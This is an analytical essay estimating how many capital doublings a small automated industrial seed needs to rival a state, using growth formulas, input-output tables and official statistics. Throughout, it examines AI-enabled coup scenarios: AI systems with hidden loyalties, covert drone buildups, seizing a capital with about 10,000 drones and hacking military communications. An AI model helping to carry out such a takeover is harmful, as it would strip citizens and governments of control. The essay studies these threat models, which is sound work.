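# How many doublings separate a small industrial seed from a state's industrial base, and how long they take

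## The question and the basic formula

Industrial capacity is the stock of machines, buildings and power supply that an economy uses to make things, including more industrial capacity. If a set of factories can build a second set like itself, and the two sets then build two more, the stock doubles at regular intervals and can grow from small to very large. Writers on artificial intelligence and political power have applied this arithmetic to a hypothetical private group that owns a modest number of factories able to run and copy themselves without workers. They ask how long the group would need to match the industrial base of a major state.

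People ask this question because military power depends on industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that American war planners paid for early tables of what each industry buys from every other to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. He argues that military power still depends on industry, and that a small country with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous country without it. If he is right, the same may hold between groups within a country.

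*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, an Oxford group that studies the effects of advanced AI, covers that domestic case. It describes four ways someone could seize a state with military AI. Three of them, which are making the army's AI systems obey one person, exploiting loyalties that a developer has hidden in those systems, and hacking, work only if the state has already given its forces autonomous weapons. The fourth, building a new military force quickly and in secret, does not require this. The researchers acknowledge that today a private army would take many people a long time to raise, and that the state would notice it and shut it down long before it became dangerous. They expect AI to weaken both obstacles. One project's AI systems could put more thought into weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and machines could do the design and manufacturing,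 so there would be no workers who could reveal the project.

Their illustration is a company that raises trillions of dollars, builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots, and orders an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. Such a company starts close to the scale of a major state's industry, so the number of doublings hardly matters. The claim is harder to support for a group that starts small. Tom Davidson of Forethought described two versions on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025. In one, a few factories that seem to make industrial robots secretly make military drones. As few as 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup, because past coups have depended on seizing symbolic targets and keeping other units out of the fight. In the other, a company openly expands for years through materials, construction, energy and robotics, until it could switch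 to making weapons within a few months.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, found this the strangest of Davidson's scenarios, since a private group would have to overcome an existing military, and the American one is very powerful. A sceptic could add that a handful of factories is almost nothing compared with a state's industry. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (podcast interview, August 2025), Davidson called coups by companies "more of a speculative idea" because they have no precedents. He also said that the idea of a coup run from one group of automated factories depends on accepting the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI.

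One side points to the speed of growth and the other to the size of the starting base, and a short formula includes both.

### Seed, target and doublings

The seed is the productive capital (machines, robots, buildings and power supply) that the buildup starts with. The target is the amount it has to grow to, such as the manufacturing capital of a major state. Seed and target need the same unit, whether dollars, tonnes or robots, because the calculation uses only their ratio.

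A doubling is growth by a factor of two from any starting size. Going from 1 machine to 2 is one doubling, and so is going from a million to two million. The doubling time is how long the productive capital takes to double. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson puts the doubling time of human society at a quarter of a million years in the foraging era, about a thousand years under farming, and fifteen years now. The growth rate, g, expresses the same speed as a continuous yearly rate.

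The formula follows from counting. After one doubling a seed S has become 2S, after two it has become 4S, and after N doublings it has become S × 2^N. The buildup ends when S × 2^N equals the target. Divide both sides by S and take the logarithm to base 2, which is the power to which one must raise 2 to get a given number:

N = log2(target / seed)

time = N × doubling time

On a calculator without base-2 logarithms, take the natural logarithm of the ratio and divide by 0.693.

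If one machine builds a copy of itself every year, and every copy does the same, the number of machines at the end of each year is 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Reaching 1,000 machines takes ten doublings, which matches the formula, since log2(1,000) is about 9.97. If each copy took six months, the same ten doublings would take five years. Reaching 2,000 machines would take one more doubling.

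Growing by a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings. US manufacturing capital is roughly 5.4 trillion dollars, about 5,400 times a seed of 1 billion dollars of productive capital, so the seed would have to double about 12.4 times to match it.

The formula can also be rearranged to show that a stock grows by a factor of 2^(t / doubling time) in t years. Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which is 2^(2/1).

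### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Many estimates come as a growth rate, and the reader has to convert. A large stock of machines does not double in steps as the ten-year example did. Some machine or other is finishing a copy on any given day, so the stock grows smoothly. At a continuous rate g, a seed S becomes S × e^(g × t) after t years, where e is 2.718. It has doubled when e^(g × t) equals 2. Taking natural logarithms gives g × t = 0.693, and so

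doubling time = 0.693 / g

with g as a decimal, 0.70 for 70%.

A phrase like "70% a year" can cause mistakes because it has two meanings. If it is a continuous rate, the stock doubles in 0.693 / 0.70, or 0.99 years, and after twelve months is 2.01 times its starting size. If it is a compound yearly rate, the ordinary meaning for interest on a savings account, the stock doubles in 1.31 years and after twelve months is 1.70 times its starting size. The formula uses a continuous rate, so a compound rate r must first be converted with g = ln(1 + r), which gives 0.531 for 70%.

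| Rate as quoted | Doubling time if continuous | Doubling time if compound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 14.2 years |
| 70% a year | 11.9 months | 15.7 months |
| 100% a year | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 200% a year | 4.2 months | 7.6 months |

Confusing a compound annual growth rate with a continuous one does little harm at the speeds of an ordinary economy, but it matters at the speeds of self-copying factories. Someone who reads a compound 70% as continuous gets 9.9 years for ten doublings, when the right answer is 13.1. A stock that doubles every year has a compound rate of 100%, and anyone who puts 1.00 into the continuous formula gets a doubling time of 8.3 months and finishes the ten doublings three years early. The reverse mistake, taking a continuous rate for a compound one, makes the buildup look slower than it is. A reader can tell which rate an author means from the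 size of the stock after exactly twelve months.

A third reading appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a robot that costs 100,000 dollars, works about five times the hours of a worker paid 50,000 dollars a year, and costs 25,000 dollars a year to run. They round its return to 200% a year and conclude that reinvested earnings would double the stock of robots in six months. That is right if each robot's earnings sit idle for half a year and then buy a second robot. A large fleet that spends its earnings as they come in would double in 4.2 months, because the new robots start earning at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer their figure only as a rough indication, and waiting for robots to arrive would lengthen the doubling time, but a gap of nearly two months per doubling adds up to about 18 months over ten doublings.

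### What has to be true

The formula holds exactly only under four conditions. First, machines must do all the work of making more machines. Second, the group must reinvest everything left after upkeep in expansion. In a toy case from MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories that could copy themselves every two years take about two and a half years to double if only three quarters of them work on copies. Binder finds that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles in 20 months, compared with roughly a year if it reinvests everything. Third, the doubling time must stay constant, with no shortages lengthening it and no inventions shortening it. Fourth, the state's industrial base must not grow, even in response to the group, and the state must not send police to the factory.

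This kind of growth differs from ordinary growth because it is fully automated, meaning that machines do all the work needed to make more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that machines have until now complemented people, so a country that keeps adding machines runs out of people to operate them, and each further machine adds less. Binder makes the same point about investment. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so the United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories can build their own workers, that limit disappears.

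The condition covers every task in mining, construction, machining, assembly, power and chips. It leaves out medicine, law and childcare, which aren't needed to build a lathe. Binder thinks a few gaps would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then machines could probably do the remaining tasks too. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, about a third of the 12.4 needed to close the gap. The gaps would also make secrecy harder, which Binder has no reason to consider when writing about whole economies. The build-out that Forethought describes stays hidden because no workers are there to report it, but a factory that needs people for one task in twenty has workers who could.

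Physical production in late 2026 is a long way from meeting the condition. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, and guessed that the world was making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes with simple grippers, and that language models were running robot arms and flying drones. He also wrote that the economy has few autonomous robots, that the machine tools for building more are in short supply, and that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist. His assessment carries some weight because the same essay argues that automated industry would grow explosively, and the low starting point is a difficulty he has to address.

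Binder does not think hardware is the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, with a person at the controls. The machines lack control good enough to replace that person, and Binder expects it to come from artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to it, and that nobody knows whether it will come in 2030 or in 2050. The time given by the formula starts only when some group owns a seed that can copy itself.

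## Choosing a unit, a seed and a target

Counting doublings requires choosing a unit, then a seed and a target measured in that unit. Defensible choices give answers from zero doublings to more than twenty.

### Units

The growth formula describes machines that make machines, so the natural unit is the capital stock, meaning the value or quantity of productive equipment and structures that exist at a given moment. Nobody counts it directly. The Federal Reserve's *Investment and Capital Stock Series* (2016) estimates it from investment records that go back to the 1860s for structures and the 1870s for equipment. The method, called perpetual inventory, adjusts these records for price changes, then adds new investment and subtracts wear and retirements year by year. Because the method subtracts wear, a twenty-year-old press that still runs at full speed counts for a fraction of its price new,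 and an old industrial base can produce more than its dollar value suggests. If American plants were on average half worn and still ran at full speed, a newcomer would need about twice the official figure in new machines to match their output, which is one extra doubling.

Value added is the value of an industry's annual output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates it by adding employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which is roughly what remains for the owners. Most countries publish a similar figure, so it is the easiest unit for comparing states. But much of it is labour income. US manufacturing wages and salaries were 1.14 trillion dollars in 2025, about 39% of the sector's value added, according to the Bureau's data in the *Wages and salaries* series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal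 Reserve Bank's data service. A factory without workers would have no wage bill, so if competition pushed its prices down towards its costs, the same output would count as much less value added.

A third option is to count robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) measures the speed of automated growth by the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. Price changes don't affect this measure, but it counts a warehouse cart the same as a welding arm and leaves out the factories, mines and power stations behind them. The researchers expect sets of factories to make parts for one another's machines, rather than single robots to copy themselves. They warn that growth could stall if some other kind of equipment doesn't get cheaper as fast as robots do, which could leave a group with many robots but little industry.

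Electricity and steel are easy to measure and don't depend on prices. Almost every industrial process uses electricity, but so does air conditioning, and an efficient machine counts for less than a wasteful one doing the same work. Steel is a worse unit, since a tonne of reinforcing bar counts as much as a tonne of machine tools, and chip factories add almost nothing to the total.

A stock has to be compared with a stock and a flow with a flow. A stock is measured at a moment, like the 5.4 trillion dollars of machines and buildings in American manufacturing, and a flow is measured over a period, like a year's value added. Comparing a seed of 1 billion dollars of capital with the 2.67 trillion dollars of value that American manufacturing added in 2022 gives 11.4 doublings, while using one quarter's output gives 9.4. The comparison is meaningless because the answer depends on the length of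 the period. To compare flows, one first converts the seed's capital into value added. American manufacturing adds about 49 cents of value a year per dollar of capital, so a 1 billion dollar seed that did as well would add 0.49 billion dollars a year, and the gap would be 12.4 doublings, the same as in capital. A seed that ran day and night and got twice as much value out of each dollar of capital would be 11.4 doublings away in value added and still 12.4 away in capital.

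Measuring in dollars also makes price increases look like growth, even in ordinary times. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*, US manufacturing value added rose 5.5% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 0.9% with price changes removed.

Self-copying factories would push prices the other way, and much further. Unit costs tend to fall as an industry's cumulative production grows, a relation economists call a learning curve. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before cost halves. Apart from computer chips, an outlier at a fifth of a doubling, they run from about one doubling in some chemical and hardware industries to ten in others, with three for the economy as a whole. If cost halves every three doublings, a group that multiplies its machines 5,400 times, the full 12.4 doublings of the running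 case, would cut the cost of each machine to about one eighteenth. At the new prices, the fleet would be worth only about 300 times the original seed, or 8.3 doublings. Comparing that value with a target in 2022 prices would make the group seem four doublings short, when it already had as many machines as the state.

Valuing both sides at the same day's prices fixes this, because the state's machines have become cheaper too. Counting physical units also works, as long as they stay comparable. If the group's new machines each do twice the work of the state's old ones, a count puts the group one doubling further behind than it is.

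### The official numbers

The figure of 5.4 trillion dollars comes from Forethought, which took it from Bureau of Economic Analysis data for 2022. The research note prints "$5.4bn" of physical capital and "$2.6bn" of value, but both must be trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* table for manufacturing lists 2.668 trillion dollars of value added in 2022. For capital, CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of the Bureau's tables, lists 579 billion dollars for hotels and other lodging alone in 2022, so all of manufacturing cannot have had only 5.4 billion. The error doesn't affect Forethought's own argument, which uses only the ratio of the two numbers, but it would make a count of doublings far too low. A seed of 1 billion dollars would be only 2.4 doublings away from a target of 5.4 billion.

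Forethought's figure for manufacturing capital is plausible if the unit is trillions of dollars. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* shows 33.7 trillion dollars of private capital other than housing at the end of 2022, so 5.4 trillion would make manufacturing 16% of the total. The figure is second-hand, though, and Forethought calls it physical capital without saying whether it removed intellectual property. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* counts intellectual property, including software and research, as fixed assets alongside structures and equipment, but a drug company's research doesn't help build machine tools. If a third of the 5.4 trillion were software and research, the physical target would be 3.6 trillion and the gap would shrink by 0.6 of a doubling. The Federal Reserve's *FRB Estimates of Manufacturing Investment, Capital Stock, and Capital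 Services* includes software but not research, with 30 categories of equipment, five of structures and one of software.

Fixed assets also exclude land and stocks of materials, and the manufacturing total excludes mines, railways and power stations. This doesn't match the seed, which has to include its own power supply. A target that includes everything industry depends on could use the 33.7 trillion as an upper limit, which adds 2.6 doublings. It is an upper limit because it also covers shops and offices.

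Value added figures are more reliable. The FRED table lists 2.88 trillion dollars for 2024 and 2.90 trillion for 2025. Using the 2025 figure instead of the 2022 one changes the number of doublings by about 0.1. Value added has a little more than doubled since 1997, before adjusting for inflation, so a target that grows at this pace moves slowly.

China's manufacturing value added was about 4.7 trillion dollars in 2024 at market exchange rates, about 1.6 times the American figure. Assuming Chinese factories need as much capital per dollar of value added as American ones, China's manufacturing capital would be about 8.8 trillion dollars, measured as in the running case. Matching it would take 0.7 more doublings than matching the United States.

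The difference is larger when measured in electricity. China generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 and the United States roughly 4,400, a ratio of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Industry uses a larger share of electricity in China, so the gap in industrial electricity alone would be wider still. These round figures are good enough, because a 10% error in a target changes the number of doublings by only 0.14.

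Electricity gives a rough check on the running case that doesn't depend on dollar figures. A plant that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 0.88 terawatt-hours a year. American generation is about 5,000 times that, a gap of 12.3 doublings. The running case is therefore about the same problem as growing from one such plant to the whole American grid.

### Three seeds

Ten million dollars would buy a small machine shop, or about a hundred humanoid robots without a building to house them, at the $100,000 each that Forethought assumes. One billion dollars would build a large modern plant. Anduril, an American arms company, announced in January 2025 that it would spend about that much on a factory in Ohio for drones and other autonomous weapons. One hundred billion dollars would match the amount that the chipmaker TSMC said in March 2025 it would add to its investment in Arizona.

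Companies spent 219 billion dollars on factory buildings in the United States in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* series. At that rate, the smallest seed would pay for 24 minutes of construction, the middle one for a day and a half, and the largest for five and a half months.

None of these projects is a seed in the sense the formula needs. Anduril's factory will employ thousands of people to assemble weapons from parts that other firms make, and TSMC buys its most important machines from suppliers. A real seed would have to spread its budget over metals, machine tools, electronics, construction and power, so that together they could make all their own equipment. Ten million dollars probably could not pay for all of that. The formula can be applied to a seed of any size, but a seed too small to contain the whole production chain has to buy what it cannot make, so its growth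 depends on outside sellers.

| Target | 10 million dollar seed | 1 billion dollar seed | 100 billion dollar seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of US manufacturing capital (54 billion) | 12.4 | 5.8 | already larger |
| 10% of US manufacturing capital (540 billion) | 15.7 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| US manufacturing capital (5.4 trillion) | 19.0 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Chinese manufacturing capital, scaled from value added (8.8 trillion) | 19.7 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
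| All US private capital except housing (33.7 trillion) | 21.7 | 15.0 | 8.4 |

Each step up in seed multiplies the money by a hundred and removes 6.6 doublings. A tenfold larger seed removes only 3.3, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. A group that raises 10 billion dollars instead of 1 billion still has 9.1 doublings ahead of it. The extra 9 billion would save more than sixteen years if each doubling took five years, but if each took a few weeks, the group would do better to start at once with the smaller sum.

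The same arithmetic applies to the target. Assuming that a group needs only 1% of a state's industrial base, rather than all of it, removes 6.6 doublings, as many as starting with a hundred times the money. It is easier to assume a lower target than to raise more seed money, so the target is the first thing to check in a claim about rapid industrial takeover.

### What it means to rival a state

The most demanding target is the state's whole manufacturing sector, which is the right one for a long contest in which both sides turn everything they have to war production. Even then, what to include is debatable. The National Association of Manufacturers puts durable goods, such as machinery, vehicles and electronics, at an annual rate of 1.70 trillion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, out of 3.17 trillion for all manufacturing. The rest is food, chemicals, paper and similar goods. Counting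 only durable goods lowers the target by 0.9 of a doubling.

A narrower target is the state's defence industry. Its capital is hard to measure because the accounts sort plants by what they make, and an engine factory may supply both airlines and the air force. If arms production used 5% of manufacturing capital, the target would be 270 billion dollars, and the running case would need 8.1 doublings instead of 12.4. But this assumes that the state leaves its other factories as they are. Tom Davidson describes an open buildup in which a company could switch its factories to weapons within months, and a state that saw the threat could likewise begin converting its car plants. The narrow target is therefore suitable for a surprise buildup, but the wider one is better if the state has noticed the group.

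The least demanding target is a force able to take the capital city. On 80,000 Hours, Davidson guessed, without a calculation, that the minimum would be 10,000 drones. He based this on past coups in which a few battalions were enough because the plotters did not have to match the army's tanks. He added that an AI system skilled at political strategy could build alliances and make the force look stronger than it is.

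If he is right, the doublings hardly matter. Ten thousand drones at 1,000 dollars each cost 10 million dollars. At 100,000 dollars each, the price of a humanoid robot, they cost 1 billion. A 1 billion dollar seed with ordinary American productivity adds about half a billion dollars of value a year, so it could make even the more expensive drones in about two years without growing. A group that believed his figure would have no reason to build an industrial empire and would instead have to worry about secrecy.

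The case for a small force rests on a theory of why coups succeed, for which Davidson, on AXRP, drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers dread fighting one another and want to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters win by changing those expectations, for example by capturing the radio station and announcing that the generals are with them, which soldiers believe when they see no open resistance. Plotters may also call the senior officers together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, expecting that nobody will object. By this logic, a tenth of an army can beat the rest, even if most of the rest would prefer the old government, because nobody can safely find out what the others think.

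This explains how a few battalions can win, but it fits a private company badly. The battalions belonged to the army, so when they appeared at the ministry, other soldiers had reason to think the army had changed sides. A company's drones are no evidence of that, and they look more like an invasion, which gives soldiers a reason to unite. Davidson accepts that a minority loses if the majority knows it is united. He also says that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which is close to that condition. Forethought's work on coups partly answers this by suggesting that someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into military communications and make success look inevitable. The company would then need hacking ability as well as drones, which a count of drones doesn't measure.

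Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few took place in mature democracies, and Davidson knows of none by a private group with a new technology of its own. These coups support the claim that small forces can win from inside a weak state, but they provide very little evidence about whether 10,000 machines could defeat a strong state from outside.

Keeping control of a country also differs from taking its capital. Davidson's example on AXRP is Ghana, where a military government became so widely unpopular that it handed power back. He thinks advanced AI would weaken this check, because the new rulers could replace people who refused to cooperate. But replacing a country's workforce takes an industrial base about as large as the country's own, so the targets in the lower rows of the table apply again. Policing the workforce also takes more than 10,000 drones.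 In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson imagined a million drones following individuals to make sure they did their work, and Wiblin spoke of tens of millions being ready before anyone grasped the threat. Growing from 10,000 drones to a million takes 6.6 doublings, and growing to ten million takes ten.

The figure also assumes that defenders have nothing comparable. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that in this kind of coup, the group has exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has. If a rival developer were at a similar level, or the government had its own drones, the minimum force would be larger, but nobody has estimated by how much. An ally inside the state could reduce the minimum force, because the group would not have to rival the whole state. Wiblin suggested a president who shields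 the company from the law, and Davidson agreed that this would make the scenario more plausible.

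## Estimating the doubling time from economic data

The running case takes about 12 years if the productive capital doubles every year and about 25 if it doubles every two, so an error in the doubling time can matter more than most errors in the seed or the target. Nobody has run an industry without workers, so the doubling time has not been measured directly. But it can be estimated from economic statistics on how much capital today's industry uses and how much it produces, assuming that machines do all the work and all the output goes into more machines.

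### Dividing capital by value added

The simplest estimate uses the payback period, the time a machine or factory takes to produce value equal to its own cost. A plant that cost 1 billion dollars and adds 1 billion dollars of value a year has a payback period of one year. Forethought applies this to the whole of American manufacturing in 2022, divides 5.4 trillion dollars of capital by 2.6 trillion of value added, and gets a doubling time of about two years before corrections. (The research note's summary table prints the division upside down, with value added on top, but the worked numbers are right.)

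Two years is the doubling time only if the earnings sit idle until they can pay for a complete second set of factories, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot example. Factories worth K with a payback period P earn K / P a year. If the owners spend all of that on more factories as it comes in, K grows at the continuous rate g = 1 / P, and so

doubling time = 0.693 × P

For American manufacturing, a payback time of two years implies a doubling time of 1.4 years. A very small seed doubles more slowly than the formula implies, because it may take months to earn the price of one useful machine.

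Wear lengthens the doubling time. Value added is a gross figure, so part of it has to replace equipment that wears out. If a share d of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

g = 1 / P − d

Damon Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which contains a much more detailed estimate, puts the yearly loss at 10 to 20% for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures. An industry with half its capital in each might lose 9% a year. American manufacturing adds about 49 cents of value a year per dollar of capital, so its growth rate would be 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 a year, and its doubling time 1.7 years.

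Labour income makes a larger difference. Wages and salaries took about 39% of the 2.90 trillion dollars of value that American manufacturing added in 2025. An owner who pays workers that share keeps about 30 of the 49 cents, or 21 cents after wear, and needs 3.3 years to double, while an owner whose machines do all the work keeps all 49 cents before wear. The two-year payback therefore already assumes that labour is free. Robots and chips do cost something, but in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that they would replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage, which would take about 3% of value added.

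Forethought makes rough adjustments that lower the doubling time from two years to "roughly 1 year or less". Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth, although very ambitious builders have finished in less. The ratio also leaves out the cost of labour, which Forethought puts at very roughly half the cost of making capital. Forethought expects day-and-night operation to outweigh this, and guesses that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four.

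The guess about managers accounts for most of this adjustment but has the least evidence behind it. Binder reports that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread to things AI could fix, such as poor management. AI managers might outperform the best human ones, but there is no data on that. The evidence for longer hours is better. In Binder's figures, running every plant around the clock raises output per unit of capital by about a third, which would shorten the 1.7 years above to about 1.2. Forethought's estimate of one year is therefore plausible even without the guess about managers.

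The ratio still covers only manufacturing. The price of a new machine tool includes steel, electricity and freight, which depend on mines, power stations and railways whose capital would also have to double.

### Robots that pay for themselves

Another payback calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. Forethought starts from an American manual worker who earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under AI direction, get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth about 240,000 dollars a year. If it costs 100,000 dollars to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder values a robot's work at 30 dollars an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, or about 260,000 dollars, and assumes that mass production brings the price down to 30,000 dollars, so the robot would pay for itself in six weeks.

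The two estimates use about the same value for a robot's work but different prices for the robot. At 100,000 dollars, Binder's robot would also take four and a half months to pay for itself. If owners reinvested the earnings continuously, a payback time of five months would mean a doubling time of 3.5 months, and a payback time of six weeks would mean a doubling time of about four weeks.

Neither is the doubling time of an industry, because a robot can save a worker's wage only in a plant that has other machines, power and materials. If wages are 39% of value added, a robot that replaces 260,000 dollars of labour a year belongs to a workplace that adds about 670,000 dollars of value a year. At 49 cents of annual value added per dollar of capital, that workplace needs roughly 1.35 million dollars of machines and buildings.

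The payback period of the whole package would be 2.0 years if the robot were free, 2.1 years if it cost 30,000 dollars, and 2.2 years if it cost 100,000 dollars. Binder's robot price and Forethought's differ by a factor of three, but using one instead of the other changes the payback period by little more than a month. A plant that ran day and night would need less equipment per robot, which would shorten all three payback periods without making the robot's price matter more. Once every job has a robot, another robot adds no output until there is another workplace for it.

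Forethought corrects for this problem. The 100,000 dollar price includes a share of the robot factory's cost, spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double within one year, the owners need a second factory within that year, and the factory's share of the price rises tenfold. Construction is also too slow, since factories now take one to two years to build and a five-month doubling time would require new ones in weeks.

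Forethought finds that both problems become small at a doubling time of about two years. The factory's share of the price then rises only fivefold, while each robot has much longer to earn. (Forethought writes that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8, but this hardly matters because the factory is only part of the robot's cost.) Forethought settles on one to two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's price, and again arrives at about a year or less. It gives this method less weight than the capital ratio. The two estimates are hardly independent, since the corrections add back the factories that the robot calculation left out.

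The chips that would run the robots pay for themselves even faster. Binder estimates that one server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers. It costs about 425,000 dollars, including its share of the data centre's building, cooling and power supply. He puts the payback at about a week, but the figure in his appendix of 70,000 dollars a year per worker implies two and a half weeks. Again, only part of the system pays back this fast.

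### The von Neumann growth rate

A better estimate has to count every industry that helps make the machines, whether directly or by supplying other industries. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, provide the data. Binder combines these tables with figures on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then computes the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests all its surplus output.

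An economy with only two industries can show the method. One makes machines and the other makes energy. Producing one unit of machines a year takes 1 unit of machine capital and 0.2 units of energy. Producing one unit of energy a year takes 2 units of machine capital, in the form of power stations. Each year 5% of all capital wears out.

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year. This requires 100 machines in the machine shops and 20 units of energy, and making the energy requires another 40 machines in the power stations.

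| | Machine industry | Energy industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in a year | 100 machines | 20 units of energy | |
| Energy used in a year | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Machine capital needed | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The economy has 140 machines and makes 100 new ones a year. Seven of these replace worn-out machines and 93 are additions, so the stock grows at 93 / 140, or 66% a year. The same answer follows from the capital needed per machine of yearly output, which is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4:

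g = 1 / 1.4 − 0.05 = 0.66

At a growth rate of 0.66 per year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.66 years, or about 12.5 months. Looking only at the machine shops would give a growth rate of 1 / 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 per year and a doubling time of under nine months. This is the same mistake as treating a robot's payback time as the doubling time of industry.

For the economy to stay on this path, machines have to go to the shops and the power stations in the ratio of 100 to 40. If too many went to the shops, some would stand idle for lack of power. The calculation therefore gives the best mix of industries as well as the growth rate.

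With hundreds of industries, the bookkeeping is the same but needs matrices. Let x be the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. The matrix A records the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, K the capital goods it must have in place, and D the capital goods it needs each year to replace wear. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the rate g, output has to cover all three uses:

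x = A x + D x + g K x

Rearranged, this becomes

(I − A − D)⁻¹ K x = (1 / g) x

where I is the identity matrix. The left side adds up all the capital behind each industry's output, including capital in its suppliers and its suppliers' suppliers. On the steady path, this total is the same multiple of output for every good, and that multiple is 1 / g. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that only one growth rate goes with positive output in every industry. In the two-industry case, where all capital wears out at the same 5%, one can leave D out and add the 5% to g, and the multiple is then the 1.4 found above.

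### What the American tables give

Binder used the 2017 American tables, which cover 398 industries. He estimated how much of about 60 types of equipment and buildings each industry needs. He also included roads, water systems and public power companies, because private industry depends on them. This raised the total capital from about 27 trillion dollars to 34 trillion. To price labour, he gave every industry enough robots and computing to replace its workers, at 30,000 dollars per robot body.

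He then varied how intensively plants run. The surveyed rate is how intensively they actually run. "Full production" means no machines sit idle during existing shifts, and "emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance. Running all 168 hours of the week is a theoretical limit.

| Use of plant | Free labour | Robots and chips at central prices | Robots and chips at ten times those prices |
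|---|---|---|---|
| As surveyed | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

The rates are continuous, and the doubling times are in brackets. Longer hours raise the growth rate because each machine makes more. In the two-industry example, getting twice the output from every machine halves the capital needed, from 1.4 to 0.7, and raises the growth rate from 0.66 to 1.38. Binder assumes that a machine wears out at the same rate however hard it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the 168-hour rate about 0.09 lower. He expects an automated economy to run somewhere between the emergency and 168-hour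 levels, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews.

At central prices, robots and chips slow growth by less than a tenth. If prices rise tenfold, the emergency growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, according to the table in Binder's August essay. Binder wrote that even a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, but this is a large drop, and the amount of computing needed to replace a worker is uncertain by much more than a factor of ten.

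The best mix of industries is very different from the present one. Construction would make up about 20% of output instead of 5%, machinery 17% instead of 1%, and primary metals 7% instead of 0.6%. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. A seed that lacks this mix grows more slowly at first. In Binder's separate model of the transition, the United States as a whole takes several years to reach it.

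His surveyed rate for free labour, 0.61, is higher than the 0.40 that the simple manufacturing ratio gives after wear. This is probably because he counts only equipment and structures, while the 5.4 trillion dollars may include software and research. If they made up a third of that total, leaving them out would raise the simple ratio's rate to 0.65.

Results for other countries suggest that the American rate is not unusual. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The American rate is also 0.54 with these tables, about 11% lower than with the more detailed ones. He could not find reliable data for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and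 less capital.

The rates could be too high for a new industrial group because the official capital figures that Binder uses value old equipment well below its price new. A fast-growing industry has almost no old equipment and must pay the full price. If American plants were half worn but still produced at full speed, the two-industry economy would need 2.8 units of new capital instead of the 1.4 in the statistics, and its rate would fall from 0.66 to 0.31. The true error is probably smaller, because old machines usually produce less, break down more often or do work that newer ones do better. Binder does not adjust for this error.

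The method also assumes that a small economy can use the same recipes as a large one. That is reasonable for a country. But a group producing $1 billion a year in Binder's best mix would make only about $64 million of electronics, far too little to keep a chip factory busy, so it would have to buy its chips.

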